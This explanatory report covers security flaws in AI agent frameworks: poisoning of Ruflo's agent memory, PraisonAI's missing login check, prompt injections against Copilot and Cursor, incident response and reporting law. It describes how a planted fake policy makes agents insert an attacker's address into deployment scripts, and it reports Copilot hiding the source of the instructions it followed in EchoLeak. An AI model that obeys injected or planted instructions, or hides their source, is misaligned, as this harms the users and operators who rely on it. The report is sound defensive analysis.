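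A company may also not know that it runs the faulty code. LiteLLM, the library that attackers altered in March 2026, is part of CrewAI, Microsoft GraphRAG and dozens of other agent frameworks, so a developer can install it without choosing it. Help Net Security reports that people downloaded the malicious versions nearly 47,000 times in three hours. It also cites IBM data showing that only 37% of organizations have a policy for detecting AI tools that staff adopted without approval.

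### Ruflo and the memory that stays poisoned

Ruflo is an open-source platform that coordinates groups of agents for Claude Code and Codex. All its tool calls pass through one component, the MCP bridge, which offers 233 tools, including one that runs shell commands. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* explains that Ruflo's standard setup opened the bridge to every network the computer was connected to, and that the bridge required no login. Anyone who could reach the bridge could therefore take over the agents with a single web request, without prompt injection.

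The flaw, CVE-2026-59726, has the maximum severity score of 10. But Mote points out in *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* that whether an outsider could reach an installation still depended on its firewall.

An attacker who got in could read the owner's keys for AI services, copy stored conversations and start new agents at the owner's expense. They could also write to AgentDB, a store of learned patterns that influences what the agents produce in later sessions. *RufRoot* (Callahan, 2026) describes a demonstration of this by Noma Security, which found the flaw. Its researchers planted a fake compliance policy telling the AI to include the attacker's web address in every deployment script, a program that installs software on live systems. A user who asked for such a script weeks later would get one containing that address.

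Noma reported the flaw on 30 June 2026, and Ruflo released a fix within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *Maximum severity vulnerability in Ruflo AI platform allows memory tampering*. The new version keeps the bridge off the network by default, requires a token for connections if the owner opens it up, and turns off the shell tool. But it doesn't clean AgentDB, and Ruflo warns in guidance quoted by Mote that "a patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning".

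This risk is only partly new, although SC Media calls it a new class of risk. An attacker who breaks into an ordinary online shop can change the prices in its database, and patching the website won't change them back. But the shop can check each price against its price list. An agent's memory is free text with no such list, and a fake compliance policy looks much like a real one. Mote adds that deleting the original hostile entry may not be enough, because the agent may have summarized it or merged it into others. The text also affects what the agent does next, so altering it is more like altering a program than a price.

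There is no public evidence that anyone attacked Ruflo's users this way. MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026), the official record of the flaw, includes a CISA note that lists exploitation as "none". CISA wrote the note about an hour after the record appeared on 9 July, so it can't cover what happened later. Action1's *CVE-2026-59726* also reports no verified attacks.

Roval AI's *Agent memory poisoning* reports that in 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 attempts to plant instructions in the memory of AI assistants. The attempts were connected to 31 companies, all legitimate businesses, and some used "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The count doesn't show how many attempts worked. Planting instructions this way requires only an assistant that saves what it reads, not a bug in the software, so there may be nothing to patch.

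### The order of response

Suppose the online shop learns that its support agent has run on a vulnerable framework for two months. The order of the shop's next steps matters, because some can undo others or destroy evidence.

1. Stop the agent. It can do more damage in an hour than the shop can investigate in a day. Pausing its machine is better than deleting it, because the machine may hold traces of the attack.
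2. Revoke every credential the agent could read, and check that the old ones no longer work. An attacker can use a stolen key from anywhere, so stopping the agent doesn't stop them. Cline's intruder used a token that Cline thought it had already revoked. The shop shouldn't give the agent new credentials yet, since an attacker could steal those through the same bug.
3. Copy the logs to another system. Noma's demonstration ended with the deletion of the attacker's traces, and rebuilding the machine would delete more.
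4. Patch the framework. If the attacker could run programs, the shop should also rebuild the machine from a clean copy, because an update won't remove a backdoor.
5. Inspect the agent's memory or replace it. GajShield, a security vendor, recommends comparing the memory with a trusted backup and considering a reset if nobody can prove it is intact. The shop would lose some notes on customers, which is a small price. A company whose agents had built up a year of useful patterns would have more reason to inspect them one by one.
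6. Search the whole period of exposure for signs of an attack, in the agent's records and in every system it could reach.

Callahan's instructions for Ruflo begin with blocking the bridge's ports, which keeps the attacker out, and they put the update before the new keys. The main thing is to cut off access first and issue new credentials only after the repair.

Microsoft tells companies that use Semantic Kernel to work out how long each installation was vulnerable, from when they first deployed a vulnerable version to when they installed the fixed one. The date of the public announcement doesn't matter, because an attacker may have found the flaw earlier. Microsoft recommends checking the agent's machine over that period for unexpected programs started by the agent, unusual outgoing connections, and files that would let an attacker return. If a company finds any of these, it should treat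 the whole machine as compromised.

Microsoft's ready-made searches look back only 30 days. The shop would have to extend them to two months, which works only if it has kept its logs that long. The searches also look for programs that attackers ran. If a hostile ticket only made the agent misuse the refund tool, there would be no strange program to find, so the shop would have to check the refunds.

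If the attacker poisoned the agent's memory, the period to search extends past the update until the shop cleans or replaces the memory, since anything the agent produced before then may contain the attacker's instructions.

Even good logs may not show where an attack came from. In EchoLeak, according to Fortune (2025), Copilot hid the source of the instructions it had followed, so the user couldn't trace what had happened.

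### How much time a company has

PraisonAI, an open-source framework for running several agents together, came with an older server program whose login check was turned off. Anyone who could reach the server could list its agents or start their work. GitHub published a warning at 13:56 UTC on 11 May 2026. At 17:40, a scanner that identified itself as "CVE-Detector/1.0" requested the list of agents without logging in. *CVE-2026-44338* (Clark, 2026) gives the gap as 3 hours, 44 minutes and 39 seconds. Clark works for Sysdig, a security company that runs early-warning systems on several cloud services to measure such gaps.

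The scanner's request succeeded, confirming that the missing login check could be exploited. But the scanner never sent the second kind of request, which would have started the agents. Clark thinks it was compiling a list of vulnerable servers for later use. The Hacker News (2026) describes the activity as attempted exploitation, while the database GCVE (2026) lists the flaw as exploited, with 70% confidence in "successful exploitation". GCVE's entry came two days after Clark's article and may be based on the same observation. Clark's evidence shows that the probe was fast and successful, but not that it harmed a victim.

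The possible harm also varied between servers, because the vulnerable server ignores the caller's message and runs the workflow its owner configured. An attacker could run up the owner's bill for AI services by starting the workflow repeatedly, but couldn't give the agents new instructions this way. Clark warns that the attack would not be evident in the application's own logs, where a request without a login looks the same as a legitimate one.

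One fast probe doesn't show how quickly attackers usually move. Clark says that Sysdig has seen the same pattern with several other AI tools, but Sysdig sells monitoring software and has an interest in the conclusion. Still, few companies could have updated in time, because the newest version of PraisonAI on PyPI was still vulnerable when the warning appeared. A server that accepted connections only from its own machine would have been safe from the scanner without an update.

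OWASP's 2026 report gives an idea of how many security advisories there are to keep up with. According to Help Net Security, OWASP tracks 53 agent projects, 28 of them coding agents. The workflow platform n8n had published the most advisories, 57, followed by Claude Code with 22, AutoGPT with 15, Dify with 13 and Roo-Code with 11. These counts don't show which projects are safest, because a popular project attracts more people looking for bugs, and a project that never publishes its flaws would have a count of zero.

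Seven of the projects release a new version at least once a day, and trycua/cua averaged one every eight hours, so reviewing each of its updates before installing it would mean about three reviews a day. Skipping the review is also risky, as people who installed the malicious versions of LiteLLM found. Those versions were available for only three hours, so a company that always waited a day before updating would have avoided them. But the same wait would have left a PraisonAI server open to the scanner. It is probably best to delay routine updates and to install security fixes immediately after checking that the project announced them.

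### Who can fix what

| Party | What it can repair | What it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How often the model follows injected instructions | Bugs and excessive permissions in other people's tools |
| Framework maintainer | Sinks in its own code, and unsafe default settings | Installations whose owners don't update |
| Tool provider, such as the author of an MCP server | Missing logins, permission checks and input checks | The permissions a customer gives the agent |
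| Deploying organization | Permissions, credentials, network access, memory and the installation of updates | The model, and any service that someone else runs |

How fast a fix reaches people depends on who runs the software. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers didn't have to do anything. Ruflo's maintainer wrote a fix much faster than Microsoft did, but every owner of a copy had to install it.

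The parties often disagree about which software is at fault. OX Security, a security research company, found a way to run commands through Anthropic's official MCP software kits. BeyondMachines reports more than 150 million downloads of the kits and about 200,000 potentially vulnerable installations. The published CVEs it lists are for products built on the kits, such as GPT Researcher and Agent Zero.

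In one of these products, Flowise, a logged-in user could add an MCP server and specify the command that starts it. Flowise then ran that command on its own machine. VPN Central's *Critical Flowise flaw enables command execution through MCP adapters* says that an attacker could get around Flowise's checks against this. Version 3.1.0 fixes the flaw.

HEAL Security's *Critical Vulnerability In Flowise Allows Remote Command Execution Via MCP Adapters* attributes the vulnerability to a design decision in the kits that every developer who uses them inherits. If that is right, one change by Anthropic could protect many products that would otherwise need separate patches. A counterargument is that starting a local program is a normal way to connect to an MCP server, and the kit has no way to distinguish legitimate commands from malicious ones. Flowise knew that the command came from one of its users,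 so it would therefore have to fix its own product whatever Anthropic did. But when several products have the same flaw, a safer default in the shared kit would probably prevent more harm than separate patches.

The deploying organization has the most complete view, because only it knows which tools, permissions and data it has combined. A shop that gives a refund tool to an agent that reads strangers' tickets can't expect the model's developer to make that safe. An owner who followed the standard instructions is harder to blame. Ruflo's default setup exposed the bridge, and Clark notes that a configuration file generated by PraisonAI turned off the login check without warning the owner. Maintainers should bear the main responsibility for such defaults, because they can correct them once for everybody.

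### Is a successful injection a vulnerability?

Many companies use CVE numbers to decide what to repair first, but vendors don't always agree that a prompt injection deserves one.

In January 2026, security engineer John Russell published four problems he had reported in Copilot. They included injections that revealed the system prompt, a way to get forbidden file types past the upload filter, and the ability to run commands in Copilot's sandbox. HackingPassion quotes Microsoft's reply that the cases "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". TecnetOne reports that Microsoft based its refusal on its official criteria for vulnerabilities, and that the refusal started a debate about whether such behaviour is a flaw or a known limitation of language models.

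A reasonable argument supports Microsoft's position. Someone who runs commands in a sandbox that holds only their own files has gained little. Every current model will also follow some injected text, so assigning a CVE to each successful prompt could produce an endless list of entries with no patched version to install, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

If a vendor treats injection as expected behaviour, customers may never hear about a problem they could have limited themselves, for example by disconnecting a tool. Vendors also distort the statistics when they decline to record a flaw. Ma and colleagues' count of flaws that require a model's involvement, for example, leaves out these cases.

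Microsoft accepts some of these reports. It assigned a CVE to EchoLeak, a flaw that could let a stranger's email expose a company's files, even though customers had nothing to install. A flaw in the coding tool Cursor also received a CVE, CVE-2026-22708. An injection could change hidden settings on a developer's machine so that harmless commands the developer had approved, such as listing a project's branches, ran the attacker's code.

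The practical test these cases suggest is whether the injection lets someone do what their own permissions forbid. EchoLeak and the Cursor flaw clearly meet this test. Running commands in one's own sandbox probably doesn't, unless the sandbox also holds other people's data. Revealing the system prompt is borderline, since the text belongs to the vendor but shouldn't contain secrets.

A vendor can also refuse to fix a flaw that it should fix by this test. The Hacker News reports that the security company XM Cyber found a way for someone with minimal permissions in Google's Vertex AI to take over accounts with far greater permissions and read all chat sessions. The attack didn't involve prompt injection. Google said the services were "working as intended", which left customers to review who held even the weakest role. However, Google did fix the Gemini calendar flaw, in which a prompt injection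 exposed private meetings.

### What the law requires

Most instructions about securing agents are advice. A company breaks no law by ignoring the UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice on prompt injection, for example. A notice can be binding for only some of its readers. CISA's three-day deadline for fixing the MONAI Label flaw was binding for US federal agencies, but was only advice for a private hospital with the same software.

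Binding rules mostly concern reporting. Help Net Security says OWASP's report tracks 42 regulatory instruments in ten jurisdictions. Help Net Security is also the source for the deadlines in the table, except those for the Cyber Resilience Act.

| Law | Who must report | First deadline |
|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU) | Financial companies | 4 hours, for major incidents |
| NIS2 (EU) | Operators of essential and other important services | 24 hours, for an early warning |
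| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | 24 hours, for an early warning |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Developers of the most advanced AI models | 72 hours |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of the most advanced AI models | 15 days |

The two American laws would not apply to the online shop, which only uses a model. The Cyber Resilience Act could apply to the vendor that sells the support agent in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, its Article 14 has required manufacturers to report severe security incidents and any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours. The Act largely exempts open-source software that nobody makes money from, so it may not cover many of the frameworks inside commercial agents.

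The duty to report a vulnerability depends on evidence of exploitation, so the disagreement over PraisonAI has practical consequences. A manufacturer that learned of a similar probe would have to decide whether a scanner had exploited the flaw if it got past the login check but started nothing. It would have to decide quickly, probably before anyone had finished searching the logs or checking the agents' memory.
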